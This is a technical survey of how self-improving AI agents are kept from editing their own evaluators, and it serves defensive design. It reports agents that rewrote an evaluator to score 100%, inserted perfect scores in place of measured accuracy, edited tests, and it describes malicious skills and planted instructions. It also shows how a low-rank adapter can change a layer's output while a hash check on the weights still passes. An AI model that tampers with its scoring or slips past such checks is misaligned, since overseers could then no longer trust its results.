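*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different models can improve another agent's harness. The models can't change their own harnesses. The last system, from *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), improves agents whose code has to work and resist attack.

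| System | Editable parts | Protected parts | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | Instruction step, choice of parent, evaluation | Sandbox |
| HyperAgents | Task code and improvement code | Model, evaluation and usually choice of parent | Sandbox, human oversight |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Seven kinds of harness component | Verifier, run records, recording program, model settings | Read-only access outside the workspace |
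| CORAL | Solution code, shared notes and procedures | Grader | Private directory, separate process, instructions |
| Lean proof agents | Proof methods, prompts, tools, improvement logic | Proof checker, evaluation, rules for changing the test tasks | Separate processes, copied workspace, undoing or rejecting changes |
| Evo-Bench | Another agent's harness | The improver's own harness, both models, final test tasks | Separate sandbox, tasks withheld until the end |
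| Harmony Harness | Nearly the whole harness | Evaluator, task definitions, tests | Write lists, restored copies, containers |

### Parts that are hard to place

The evaluator clearly belongs among the protected parts, because an agent's scores are meaningless if the agent can change the evaluator. Other parts are harder to classify, because editing them can raise the score through either real improvement or shortcuts.

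Lin and colleagues, for example, protect the model's settings because an agent could otherwise score higher by switching to a different model or raising its reasoning budget, without improving its harness. In an experiment described below, Shah and Kathrotia left a related setting editable, the limit on how many turns an agent may take per task, and one method raised it from 12 to 28. More turns can help on long tasks, but they also cost more.

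An agent's own tests are even harder to classify as editable or protected. The harness in Yu and colleagues' system includes tests of itself, which have to change as the harness changes. But as they point out, the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it. Their system therefore rejects a new version if any named check from its parent's tests is missing. This resembles an attenuated capability that lets the holder add checks but not remove them.

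The choice of test tasks can also depend on the agent. In the Lean system, a fixed set of tasks would be too hard for early versions or too easy for later ones, so the tasks change between rounds under fixed rules:

- The best agent must solve more than 30% of the current tasks before any of them change.
- The system may retire a task only if every agent it tested in that round solved it.
- The replacement comes from the next level of difficulty if the best agent solves at least 70% of the tasks at the current level, and from the same level otherwise.

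The agents can't edit the tasks or the rules, but their results influence their future tests. Li and colleagues report that the best agent they evaluated from this run solved 45.1% of 244 separate test problems, compared with 12.7% for the original agent and 32.0% for the best agent from a run with fixed tasks. Some influence over the evaluator appears to have helped here, and Lean still checked every proof.

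HyperAgents makes the improvement code editable, while Evo-Bench protects it. Making this code editable also raises the question of which permissions a rewritten version should inherit.

### Sandboxes, file permissions and instructions

None of the seven systems gives its editing process object capabilities. The closest common substitute is a sandbox such as a container. An engineer chooses which folders appear inside, and a program in the container can't name the others, which is like giving the program a few references to large folders. Inside the container, a shell command from HyperAgents' meta agent still has ambient authority, so the evaluator is safe only if it stays outside or the host restores it before each test.

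Read-only access, as in Agentic Harness Engineering, works more like an access-control list. The editing agent can name and read the verifier, but the system blocks its writes. This protects the verifier's integrity but not its confidentiality. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) illustrates the difference with programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests, which read-only access would prevent. Others changed how their programs' results compared with the expected answers, which requires no write access to the tests.

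CORAL relies partly on conventions. Each agent has its own git worktree, a separate working copy of the project. Worktrees keep agents from accidentally overwriting one another's work, but they don't limit what a shell command can open. Qu and colleagues also prompt the agents never to run git commands directly. The grader's safety depends on whether an agent's process has permission to open the private directory, which neither the worktrees nor the prompt determines.

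Shah and Kathrotia's experiment gives some evidence that instructions can be weak. One method could improve the agent only by adding written rules to a file. Its first rule forbade the agent from finishing with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar software project, the number of runs that ended this way rose from three (15%) to six (30%). The rise could be chance, but the rule clearly didn't stop the behavior. Another method put similar checks into the harness's code, and the number fell to zero.

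The Lean system has the most thorough separation of the seven. When an agent attempts a theorem, the fixed program does the following:

1. It copies the workspace and runs the agent's code in a separate worker process, so it never loads that code into its own process.
2. It receives a proof and ignores any claim the agent makes about whether the proof is correct.
3. It combines the proof with the original statement of the theorem and checks both with a trusted copy of Lean.
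4. It rejects proofs that contain commands for defining something new at the top level, since the agent could use these to substitute a different theorem. It also rejects Lean's placeholders for missing steps.
5. If it detects a change to its own files or to the checker's settings, it undoes or rejects the change and records it.

However, much of the system's strength comes from working with proofs, which a checker can verify without any information from the agent about how it found them. A coding agent's evaluator usually has only a limited set of tests, so a program can pass them and still be wrong.

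### Snapshot and restore in Harmony Harness

Yu and colleagues' system shows how a developer can combine several of these methods without a capability system. One round works roughly as follows:

1. **Diagnosis.** A model with read-only tools studies the failures of the current version and suggests a cause. It must quote at least 24 characters from a file of actual results. If the quotation doesn't match after one retry, the system drops the suggestion.
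2. **Scope.** A short call to the model decides whether the edit should apply generally or only to the current benchmark. The system turns this decision into a list of folders that the next editing step may write to.
3. **Snapshot.** The system saves a copy of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests.
4. **Edit.** The editing step changes one kind of component, such as tools. The system undoes any change outside the listed folders.
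5. **Restore.** The system puts the saved scoring files back.
6. **Validation.** The system checks that the new version loads, that it runs with a stand-in for the model, and that the old checks are still present. A version that fails gets one chance at repair.
7. **Evaluation.** The new version attempts the tasks in an isolated container without network access. The container holds neither the reference solutions nor the tasks reserved for the final test.

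A round can contain several editing steps, and the system takes a new snapshot before each of them.

The list of folders comes close to least authority. A step that repairs tools may write to the tool folders and a few related ones, but not to the code that controls the agent's workflow. The software that carries out the model's edits enforces the list, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following its prompt. However, the step refers to files by name, so this is access control by list rather than by capability.

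Snapshot and restore protects the scoring files by saving their content before the edit and writing it back before the next test, whatever the editing step did. The agent may change the evaluator temporarily, whereas a capability system would block the attempt immediately.

Restoring files is easy to add to existing software, since the agent can keep its ordinary shell and editing tools. It also depends on conditions that a missing reference would not:

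- The agent must be unable to change the saved copy or the program that restores it.
- The evaluator must not run between the edit and the restoration.
- The snapshot must cover everything that affects the score, including shared libraries and files that the agent may have added.

Even then, the method doesn't keep the test answers secret, so Yu and colleagues separately leave the reference solutions and final test tasks out of the container.

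They also tested what happens without these protections. They turned off the restoring of files and the isolated container for each evaluation, then let the agent improve itself. It went straight to the evaluator's main file and edited it, and the run reported 100% on every measure. For comparison, the original harness produced code that was both working and secure on 46.7% of the same system's 30 training tasks. Yu and colleagues describe the 100% as "no measurement at all". They don't give a number of runs, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would do this. It does show that an agent can find this shortcut during ordinary self-improvement. (A different variant reached 100% with every protection on, through edits it was allowed to make.)

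Meta-Harness, one of the comparison systems, has no code that protects the scoring files, so anyone who runs it has to add that protection from outside.

### An audit of real self-edits

The unprotected run was a deliberate test. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) studied what such agents do in ordinary research runs by using a language model to look for suspicious edits in published records.

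They sort each suspicious edit by the job of the code it affects and by the requirement it breaks. The code may run a version of the agent, score its results, choose which versions to keep, record what happened or pass information to later rounds. The requirement may be, for example, that a record match the event it describes, that an action stay within its permitted area, or that all the required data be present. In their opening example, a large and mostly harmless change contains two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the system saves it.

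To test their auditor on edits already known to break a requirement or not, Wang and colleagues took real changes from three self-improving systems and had a model insert pairs of edits. One edit in each pair broke a requirement, while the other appeared to serve the same purpose in the same place without breaking any. They compared several auditors on these pairs and chose GPT 5.6 Luna for the main audit. It located 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A larger model from the same family located 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, but cost about 31 times as much.

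The main audit covered HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, ADAS, AFlow and ScientistOne. ADAS writes programs for new agents, and AFlow searches for better workflows. ScientistOne, an automated research system, changes its working files and settings but doesn't improve its own harness. Going by the totals, the audit produced 774 findings in about 900 rounds.

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings still present in the final best agent | Job most often affected, or a notable share |
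|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable | Running the agent (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 on average | Scoring (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 on average | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 on average | Running the agent (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 on average | Scoring (38%) |

Suspicious edits often survived into later versions of an agent. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some that appeared in the first ten rounds were still in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. A new version inherits most of its parent's code, so one early edit can affect everything built on it. AFlow's shorter runs accumulated few suspicious edits, and some of its final agents had none.

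These rates probably do not measure cheating, because Wang and colleagues define tampering by what an edit does, regardless of whether the model intended harm or the edit raised the score. An ordinary bug that loses half the test results could therefore count as tampering.

False alarms also add up, because one round may contain many edits. If a round has n harmless edits and the auditor wrongly flags each with a chance of 6.3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false finding is

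1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ

This is about 18% for three edits, close to AFlow's whole rate, and about 48% for ten. The real error is probably smaller, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble bad ones, and most ordinary edits don't. The auditor also missed a quarter of the bad edits, which would make the measured rates too low. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of real findings by hand, but the high rates for ADAS and HyperAgents are still better treated as rough estimates.

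The design of a guard depends on whether the edits changed the official evaluator or the agent's own scoring code. The audit's categories don't settle this, since they describe what the code does, not whether it is part of the agent. In HyperAgents, the edits probably affected the agent's own code, because Zhang and colleagues kept the official evaluation fixed and their agents invented their own ways of tracking performance. Shah and Kathrotia cite the audit as evidence that agents frequently weaken tests or edit scoring scripts when they have write access to them. That may be true, but the published rates include many other kinds of fault, so they don't show how often agents did this.

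If most of the findings were in the agents' own code, a guard around the official evaluator would have allowed them. The official scores would still be correct, but an agent that keeps false records of its own performance could base its next edits on those records. An audit can catch some of these edits afterward, but it can't replace the guard, because an auditor that misses a quarter of bad edits would eventually let one reach an unprotected evaluator.

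### Free rewriting against gated edits

Restrictions might also block useful edits. Shah and Kathrotia compared several ways of improving a simple coding agent. Its harness had 142 lines of Python in four files, which handled context, control, tools and final checks. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and other Gemini models wrote the edits. The final test had 40 bug-fixing tasks, half from a software project that the system had used during improvement and half from another project.

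In free rewriting, the model could replace all four files at once, and the system didn't check whether the result was better. In gated editing, the model changed one file at a time, and the system kept each change only if the agent did well on separate tasks and used no more than 110,000 tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) per task. Shah and Kathrotia then ran the finished harnesses on a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, without further edits.

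| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tasks solved with the stronger model | Tokens per task with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 114,800 | 4 of 40 | 140,400 |
| Written rules only | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 6 of 40 | 143,900 |
| Free rewriting | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 12 of 40 | 284,700 |
| Gated edits | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 46,700 | 15 of 40 | 64,800 |

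The gate accepted edits that shortened old tool output, limited how much of a file the agent saw at once, and stopped the agent from finishing without a tested change. It rejected an edit that raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. That edit improved the score on the development tasks but lowered it on the separate tasks and exceeded the token limit.

Gated editing solved one task fewer than free rewriting and used about a tenth of the tokens. With only 40 tasks, a difference of one is far too small to show which method is better, and the results are compatible with a real gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The token saving is much clearer, but the gate is not the only possible cause. Free rewriting raised the turn limit to 28, while the gated agent kept it at 12. The gated method also used 100 trial runs during improvement, compared with 24 for free rewriting.

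The experiment also doesn't measure the drawbacks of access control, because both methods could edit the same four files and a separate program graded the results in both cases. A gate checks whether an edit is good enough to keep, while a guard controls whether a process may edit a part at all, and a system can have either one without the other. In the example agent, the host's test of each draft is a gate, and the references the host gives the proposer are a guard.

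### The cost of a smaller editable part

Yu and colleagues come closer to testing access control. They compared rewriting the whole harness at once with their method, in which each editing step can write only to certain folders. They turned off the feature that plans a new workflow for each task and measured how often the agent wrote working, secure code on 60 tasks it had not seen during improvement.

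| What the system could edit | Working and secure code |
|---|---|
| Whole harness at once | 35.0% |
| Tools only | 40.0% |
| Skills and control logic only | 48.3% |
| All of these, in separate steps | 58.3% |

Limiting what each step could edit appears to have helped, perhaps because a repair to one part couldn't break another, but permanently closing off a group of parts hurt. A developer could therefore give each editing step only a few capabilities and still make every useful part editable at some point. However, the lack of feedback from running the code may explain some of the difference, since Yu and colleagues elsewhere report the same 35.0% for a variant without that feedback.

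Allowing edits to the prompt alone seems to give up most of the benefit. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, written rules did not improve the agent on the original model. Lin and colleagues raised their agent's success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds. When they tested the new components separately, the tools, middleware and long-term memory each improved the original agent, but the new system prompt made it worse. These gains also show that an agent can improve considerably while its verifier, run records and model settings stay read-only.

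*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more mixed evidence. It applied the same four improvement methods to two coding agents, MiniSWE and Codex, on two sets of tasks. The methods could change MiniSWE's source code, but only the outer layer of Codex, such as prompts, skills, settings and external control code. Average success rose in seven of eight cases for MiniSWE and in four of eight for Codex.

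The apparent cost of restricting edits depends on the method. The two methods that emphasize engineering the agent's code and components improved both MiniSWE and Codex in every case, by about 4 percentage points on average. The two that mainly turn lessons from past runs into reusable changes improved MiniSWE in three of four cases but made Codex worse in all four. Codex's smaller editable part may not be the cause, because Codex also started with higher scores and the agents differed in other ways.

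Deciding whether to protect the improvement code is harder. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed improvement process limits progress, especially outside programming. Getting better at programming helps an agent rewrite its own code, but getting better at writing poetry may not. In their experiments, HyperAgents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on programming and better on reviewing papers and designing goals for robots. When they moved an improved HyperAgent to the new task of grading mathematical solutions, its improvement code accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

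Evo-Bench shows how much a system can gain while its improvement harness is protected. Huang and colleagues gave every model the same fixed harness for improving another agent. The best model raised that agent's score from 29.7 to 46.3 on 448 unseen tasks, close to the 47.5 achieved with a human-designed harness. Most of the gain came from search tasks, while the score on office work rose only from 38.4 to 41.6.

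The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues based their fixed harness on the design of Claude Code and added procedures for analyzing past runs and tracking experiments. HyperAgents deliberately starts with very simple improvement code, so edits to that code have more room to help. A developer who already has good improvement code may therefore lose little by protecting it, at least for tasks like those in Evo-Bench. Neither study compared editable and protected versions of the same well-designed improvement code, so the size of that loss is unknown.

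## Keeping permissions from growing when the agent changes itself

A developer who leaves the improvement code editable must decide which permissions each rewritten version gets. The same decision comes up when the proposer writes a tool, starts a second process to check its work, returns to an earlier saved state or connects to a service on another computer. Agents routinely do such things as they improve themselves. Shah and Kathrotia, for example, list subagents that review the agent's own patches among the mechanisms that automated improvers repeatedly invent.

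Every tool or skill added to an agent widens what it can ask for. In a careless runtime (the software that carries out an agent's requests), the step that shows the model a new tool also gives the tool access to files or the network, so the agent can do whatever it can ask for. Skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code, are a common example. On OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, an installed skill runs with all the agent's privileges on the machine. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026.

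### Separating requests from rights

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that keeps the two apart. Everything that a process can ask for makes up its action surface, A:

A = T ∪ S ∪ J ∪ I ∪ R

T is the set of ordinary tools, S the loaded skills, J the tools that the agent has written, I the saved states and templates it can start from, and R the remote services it can see. C is the set of capabilities that the process holds. The main rule of the system is that a change in A does not imply a change in C:

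ΔA ⇏ ΔC

The agent can therefore add any number of tools without gaining access to another file. C changes only through explicit operations that the runtime records, such as a grant from the host or a person's approval.

The runtime applies a second rule each time a process tries to do something protected, such as writing a file:

allow ⟺ live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ policy ∧ budget ∧ typed

- Live: the request comes from a process that is still active.
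- Capability: the process holds a capability that covers this action on this resource.
- Ceiling: the action is within the upper limit for the current task, if the task has one.
- Policy: the runtime's policy allows the action, or a person has approved it.
- Budget: the process has enough of its resource allowance left.
- Typed: the request is one of a fixed set of operations whose arguments the runtime can check.

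This rule doesn't include the list of tools the model can see. A separate check covers information flow, so a process with the right to send a message still can't send secret data to a recipient the host hasn't cleared to receive it.

The last condition matters because some familiar commands can run other programs. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, has options and settings that do this, so an agent that may run Git with any arguments can run nearly anything. Zhang's runtime instead offers separate operations, such as inspecting changes or creating a branch, and none of them accepts arbitrary arguments. Before changing anything, the agent must also present a code that summarizes the state of the project when it last looked. If the project has changed since then, the runtime rejects the edit.

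Zhang's capabilities are database records, not object references. Each record names a process, a resource, the rights, the issuer and any limits, such as an expiry time. When the agent names a file, the runtime looks for a matching record. This design is closer to an access-control list with an entry for every process. It keeps the four rows of the example's matrix separate, and an agent can't forge a record. But a name and a right can still come from different processes, so a privileged process could become a confused deputy.

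### A self-written tool tries to change the evaluator

Suppose the proposer runs on Agent libOS and writes a new search tool. One line of the tool's code overwrites the evaluator's answer file.

1. The proposer registers the tool. The runtime scans the code and rejects features that could load further code later, but this tool has none. The tool joins J, and C stays the same.
2. The model calls the tool. The runtime starts it in Deno, a program that runs TypeScript code, with no direct access to files, the network or other programs.
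3. The tool's only outlet is a function that sends requests to the runtime. It uses this function to request a write to the answer file. The runtime has tied the connection to the proposer's process, so it knows whose rights to check.
4. The runtime works out the full path, so a roundabout name such as "draft/../evaluator" makes no difference. It then searches the proposer's capabilities. They cover the draft, and nothing matches the evaluator.
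5. The runtime refuses the write and records the attempt. The tool gets an error message.

The new search tool acts with the rights of the process that calls it. If the proposer can write to every tool in the draft, so can the search tool, although it only needs to read a project. The ΔA rule stops rights from growing, but it doesn't reduce them to what each tool needs. To do that, a developer has to run the tool in a child process with fewer rights.

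### What children, copies and old versions inherit

A child process on Agent libOS starts with no capabilities except those that its parent explicitly passes on, and the parent can pass on only what it has:

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

The parent may attenuate a right when passing it to the child, for instance by giving it an earlier expiry time. It can't remove a restriction, so if the parent has to ask a person before each write, the child has to ask too. The parent also can't pass on a right with a limited number of uses, because both processes might then use it.

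New processes can also start from an image, a template that contains a prompt, tools and skills. An image may list the capabilities it needs, but starting a process from it doesn't grant them. In the example, the proposer writes the draft, which is in effect the image of the next agent. If the proposer added "needs write access to the evaluator" to the draft, that line would only be a request for the host or a person to consider.

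Saved states are riskier, because they may date from a time when the agent had more rights. When Agent libOS restores a checkpoint, the process gets only the rights that are in both the saved state and the current records:

C(restored) = C(saved) ∩ C(current)

Suppose the host saves a checkpoint of the proposer on Monday, when it has network access, and revokes that access on Tuesday. If the host restores that checkpoint on Wednesday, the proposer gets back its old memory and tools but not its network access. On EROS, by contrast, a restart brought back a program with all its references. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of old versions, which raises the same problem of what permissions a restored version should have.

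A crash can bring back a used right as well. Suppose a person approves a single write, and the machine fails after the write but before the runtime has recorded it. After restarting, a simple runtime would still have the approval listed as unused and would allow a second write. Agent libOS records each action before attempting it. If it can't determine afterwards whether the action happened, it marks the work as needing attention and doesn't repeat it. It passed Zhang's tests at all six stages of an operation where a crash could cause this uncertainty.

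All these cases follow one principle, that a changed agent may not exceed its parent's rights. Bhardwaj states it for skills that call other skills and proves, by induction, that it holds along a chain of any length:

C(sₖ) ⊆ C(sₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ C(s₁)

If this rule were followed strictly from one version of an agent to the next, a right that the agent dropped in round 3 would still be gone in round 50, even if a new tool needed it. The host in the example avoids this problem by starting every proposer from the same permission file, which limits the rights of every version. An agent that needs more rights than the file allows has to get them from someone else. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents with the same restriction. The system can admit new skills, but an agent can't extend its own rights while it runs.

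The rule also needs to cover versions with two parents. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that combines patches from different branches of an agent's history. If one parent could read private files and the other could use the network, a child with both rights could send the files to a stranger, which neither parent could do. Giving the child only the rights that the parents shared would prevent this.

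### Checking declared rights before installation

Bhardwaj's own tool, SkillFortify, applies the subset rule to a skill's code before anyone installs the skill. It determines from the code what level of access the skill uses for each resource (none, read, write or admin) and compares this with what the skill's author declared. Bhardwaj proves that if the tool reports no violation, no operation in the code exceeds the declared rights, but the proof covers only behavior that the analysis models.

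In a test on 540 skills, half of them malicious, SkillFortify raised no false alarms. Its F1 score of 96.15%, which combines false alarms and misses, implies that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. The 20 misses are consistent with the proof, because a skill can assemble a web address or command while it runs, where code analysis may miss it, and a malicious skill can declare every right it will abuse. Bhardwaj leaves run-time enforcement as a design for later, so the guarantee does not yet cover what a skill does while it runs.

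### Tests of Agent libOS

Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 tasks in which scripts, not a model, made the requests. Some of the scripts tried to gain rights by registering tools, loading skills, starting child processes or reusing checkpoints. Zhang also ran the tasks with one protection switched off at a time, and on three much simpler designs.

| Design | Safe tasks | Unauthorized actions among those performed | Permitted actions refused |
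|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Without narrowing of children's rights | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
| Without separate memory areas for processes | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval inside operations | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Plain wrapper around each tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
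| Fixed list of allowed tool categories | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |

The full system carried out all 119 permitted actions and no others. The rows with one protection missing show that little of this result depends on any single rule. Only one task failed when children could inherit too many permissions, so the inheritance rule has experimental support from just one scripted case. Removing the approval requirement let no harmful actions through, which suggests the tasks hardly tested it. The three simple designs show what happens without a shared check underneath the tools, but Zhang deliberately made them basic, and they don't represent commercial products.

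An earlier version of the paper reported 27 tasks, on which the system refused 7.0% of permitted actions. The software and its tests have evidently developed together, which is good engineering practice but makes the zeros less informative about tasks that nobody planned for. Zhang presents the zeros as a description of the tested tasks, not an estimate of risk in general use.

A further 42 runs used a real language model. Twelve of these were longer jobs, such as maintaining a software project or giving a customer a partial refund through a website where a customer's message contained planted instructions. The agent completed all 12 without an unauthorized action. The other 30 runs were 15 pairs. In each pair, the model saw a short list of skills and loaded tools as needed in one run, and saw every tool from the start in the other. The limits on the agent's rights were the same in both,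 but the initial tool list was 12 times as long when the model saw every tool (91,759 bytes against 7,649).

The agent achieved the intended result in all 30 runs. The short list cut the text the model had to read by about a third, but the agent needed 6.6 calls to the model per task instead of 3.7. No model seems to have written a tool for itself and then used it in any of the 42 runs, so the evidence on self-written tools comes from the scripts.

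Zhang acknowledges that Agent libOS, a Python program on an ordinary operating system, has no proofs like seL4's and controls only the actions that pass through it. Once a coding agent has the right to start ordinary programs, those programs can use all the rights of the account that runs the system, so they can bypass the restrictions on Git. Zhang recommends containers or virtual machines for such cases. Planted instructions can still change the agent's plans within its rights, and the runtime can't control what recipients do with the data they receive.

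### Signed tokens

Agent libOS keeps all its capability records in one database. An agent that works with services run by different organizations on many computers needs permissions it can carry with it. These can take the form of a signed token, a piece of text that lists what its holder may do and includes a code that reveals tampering.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2014) describes an influential design in which any holder can add limits to a token and pass it on, but nobody can remove limits. The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the key.

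Suppose a storage service holds the example's files and has a secret key K. A right can pass from the service to a small helper process in three steps:

1. The service gives the host a token for all the files, with an identifier id. The token's code is c₁ = HMAC(K, id).
2. The host adds the limit "folder = draft/tools" and gives the new token to the proposer. Its code is c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "folder = draft/tools").
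3. The proposer adds the limit "time < 15:00" and gives the result to a helper that will repair the search tool. Its code is c₃ = HMAC(c₂, "time < 15:00").

Each code is the key for the next. The helper's token contains the identifier, the two limits and c₃, but not c₁ or c₂. When the helper sends a request, the service starts from K, computes all three codes and compares the last one with the c₃ in the token. It then checks the request against both limits. At 14:50 the helper can write to the search tool but not to the evaluator, and at 15:10 it can't write to anything.

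If the helper deletes the time limit, the token needs the code c₂, which the helper never received. Adding "time < 18:00" doesn't help either, because a request must satisfy every limit. Madden (2024) writes that the earliest expiry time also applies when macaroons are combined with OAuth, a common system for granting access on the web.

The host and the proposer can narrow the token without contacting the service. A restricted view like the one described earlier would limit permissions in the same way, but some process would have to keep running and pass on every request. A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that a monitoring program has approved the request. The main technical drawback is that only the service with K can check a token, although Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that removes this restriction. Madden raises the more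 practical objections that macaroons have no formal standard and that few people like the library that comes closest to being a standard.

### Tokens that leak

A token is plain data, so whoever copies it can use it. The reach calculation for the example left out shared text files, but it has to include them because they can carry tokens. If the host's token appears in the logs, the proposer can read it and use it. Language models make such a leak more likely because they routinely copy text from one place to another.

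One remedy is to tie the token to its holder, so that a copy is useless to anyone else. Birgisson and colleagues give an example of a token that works only from one network address. Zhao and colleagues would tie each token to an agent's identity, its declared task, the chain of requests and a resource budget. They would also keep passwords and keys in a separate gateway, so the agent would never hold anything worth copying. Their paper describes this architecture but reports no tests of it.

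### Tokens for tools that change

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a signed capability for it with five parts:

c = (tool, parameters, scope, expiry, signature)

Before each call, the system would check that the agent holds a valid, unexpired capability for the tool, that the arguments are permitted, and that the kind of operation (read, write or execute) is in scope. In the example, the host could issue a capability for a file editor that accepts only paths in the draft. A table would also list which tools may follow which. The system could then block the agent from sending email straight after reading a private file, even if the agent may do each separately.

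Acharya and Gupta also address tools that change after a user has approved them. A remote tool might start as a harmless calculator and later acquire a description instructing the model to send it private files. Their system would store a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the approved description and compare it with the current description's hash before every call. Agent libOS similarly cancels old grants when a remote service's registered details change.

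Tools that the agent writes for itself raise the same problem. If the host grants network access to a tool by name, such as "the search tool", whatever the proposer next writes under that name also gets the access. If the host instead granted access to one exact version, identified by the hash of its code, the grant would end with the next edit. This protection is weaker for remote tools, because the operator can change the program on the server without changing its description.

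Acharya and Gupta haven't built their system. They estimate that it would add 4 to 9 milliseconds to each call, which is little compared with the time a model takes to respond. Their 91% coverage figure means that the design includes a defense against 21 of the 23 kinds of attack on their list, but it doesn't measure how often those defenses would work.

### Taking back a token

With a revocable forwarder, the host can cut off a live reference immediately. It can't do this with a token, because it may not know where all the copies are. Birgisson and colleagues list four ways around the problem: make tokens expire very quickly, require recent proof that the right is still valid, have the service check a list of withdrawn tokens, or split a right into parts that the holder must collect again.

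| | Reference behind a forwarder | Signed token | Record in Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When withdrawal takes effect | At the next message | At expiry, or at the next request if the service checks a list | At the next operation |
| What the issuer must arrange beforehand | The forwarder | A short life, or something for the service to check | Nothing extra |
| Narrowing a right for someone else | The holder runs a restricted view | The holder of a macaroon adds a limit | The runtime makes a narrower record |
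| What a copy of the text is worth | Nothing | Full use, unless the token is tied to its holder | Nothing |

Withdrawing only part of a chain is also harder with tokens. In the example, all three tokens share one identifier, so if the service blocks it, the host, the proposer and the helper all lose access. To cut off the helper alone, the proposer must have planned ahead, perhaps by adding a limit that requires fresh proof from a service it can instruct. With references, the proposer could have done this by putting its own forwarder in front of the helper.

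The delay matters most just before scoring, when the host has to stop the proposer from changing the draft. If the proposer holds a ten-minute token and scoring starts after two minutes, it can still swap the search tool for another eight minutes. The host could wait for the token to expire, or ask the service to check a list at every request, though checking gives up some of the independence that makes tokens attractive. It is simpler for the host to copy the draft to a folder that no earlier token covers, then score and install that copy.

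## Restricting edits to the weights of a neural network

So far, the proposer has been unable to change the example agent's weights because it can only send text to the model and read its answers. If a developer also wants the model itself to learn from each round, they have to decide which weights training may change. Software can enforce that decision exactly, but the network's behavior can still change even when some of its weights are fixed.

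### Ways to hold weights fixed

Training changes a network in many small steps. For each weight θᵢ, the training program calculates a gradient gᵢ, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error on the current examples. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ gᵢ

Here η sets the size of the step, and mᵢ is a mask, equal to 1 if the weight may change and 0 if it may not. A developer can restrict training in four main ways:

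- Write protection: the training process gets a read-only reference to the weights file, so none of the stored weights can change.
- Freezing layers: a network is a stack of layers, and the mask is 0 for every weight in the chosen ones.
- Masking gradients: the developer sets the mask weight by weight, and can also vary it from one training example to the next.
- Adapters: the whole original network is frozen, and training changes only small matrices added beside it.

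Many training programs use a running average of past gradients and shrink every weight a little at each step. A weight can therefore change even when its current gradient is zero, so a mask meant to keep some weights exactly fixed has to cover the whole update.

An operating system can enforce write protection from outside the training program. The other three methods are usually a few lines within that program, which makes it part of the trusted base. If the program is also part of the improvement code, the proposer can delete the mask. The host can at least detect any resulting change by comparing a hash of the frozen weights before and after training.

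The best-known adapter method comes from *LoRA* (2021), whose title is short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, here 16:

```
B:  4,096 × 16      =      65,536
A:  16 × 4,096      =      65,536
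B and A together    =     131,072
W:  4,096 × 4,096   =  16,777,216

131,072 / 16,777,216 = 1/128, or about 0.78%
```

On the model GPT-3, the method could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

### What a frozen matrix still allows

With the adapter in place, the layer turns an input x into

y = Wx + BAx

The adapter changes the layer's output from Wx to Wx + BAx, leaving out a constant by which implementations also multiply BAx. The output stays the same for every input only if BA = 0. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, training usually starts with B set to zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. After that, nothing in the method keeps the output near its old value.

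Even a rank of 1 is enough to replace the layer's answer to a chosen input. Take any nonzero input x₀ and any desired output y*, and set

B = y* − Wx₀ and A = x₀ᵀ / (x₀ᵀx₀)

Then Ax₀ = 1, so the layer outputs Wx₀ + (y* − Wx₀) = y*. This output does not depend on W, yet none of W's 16,777,216 numbers has changed, so a hash check of W would still pass.

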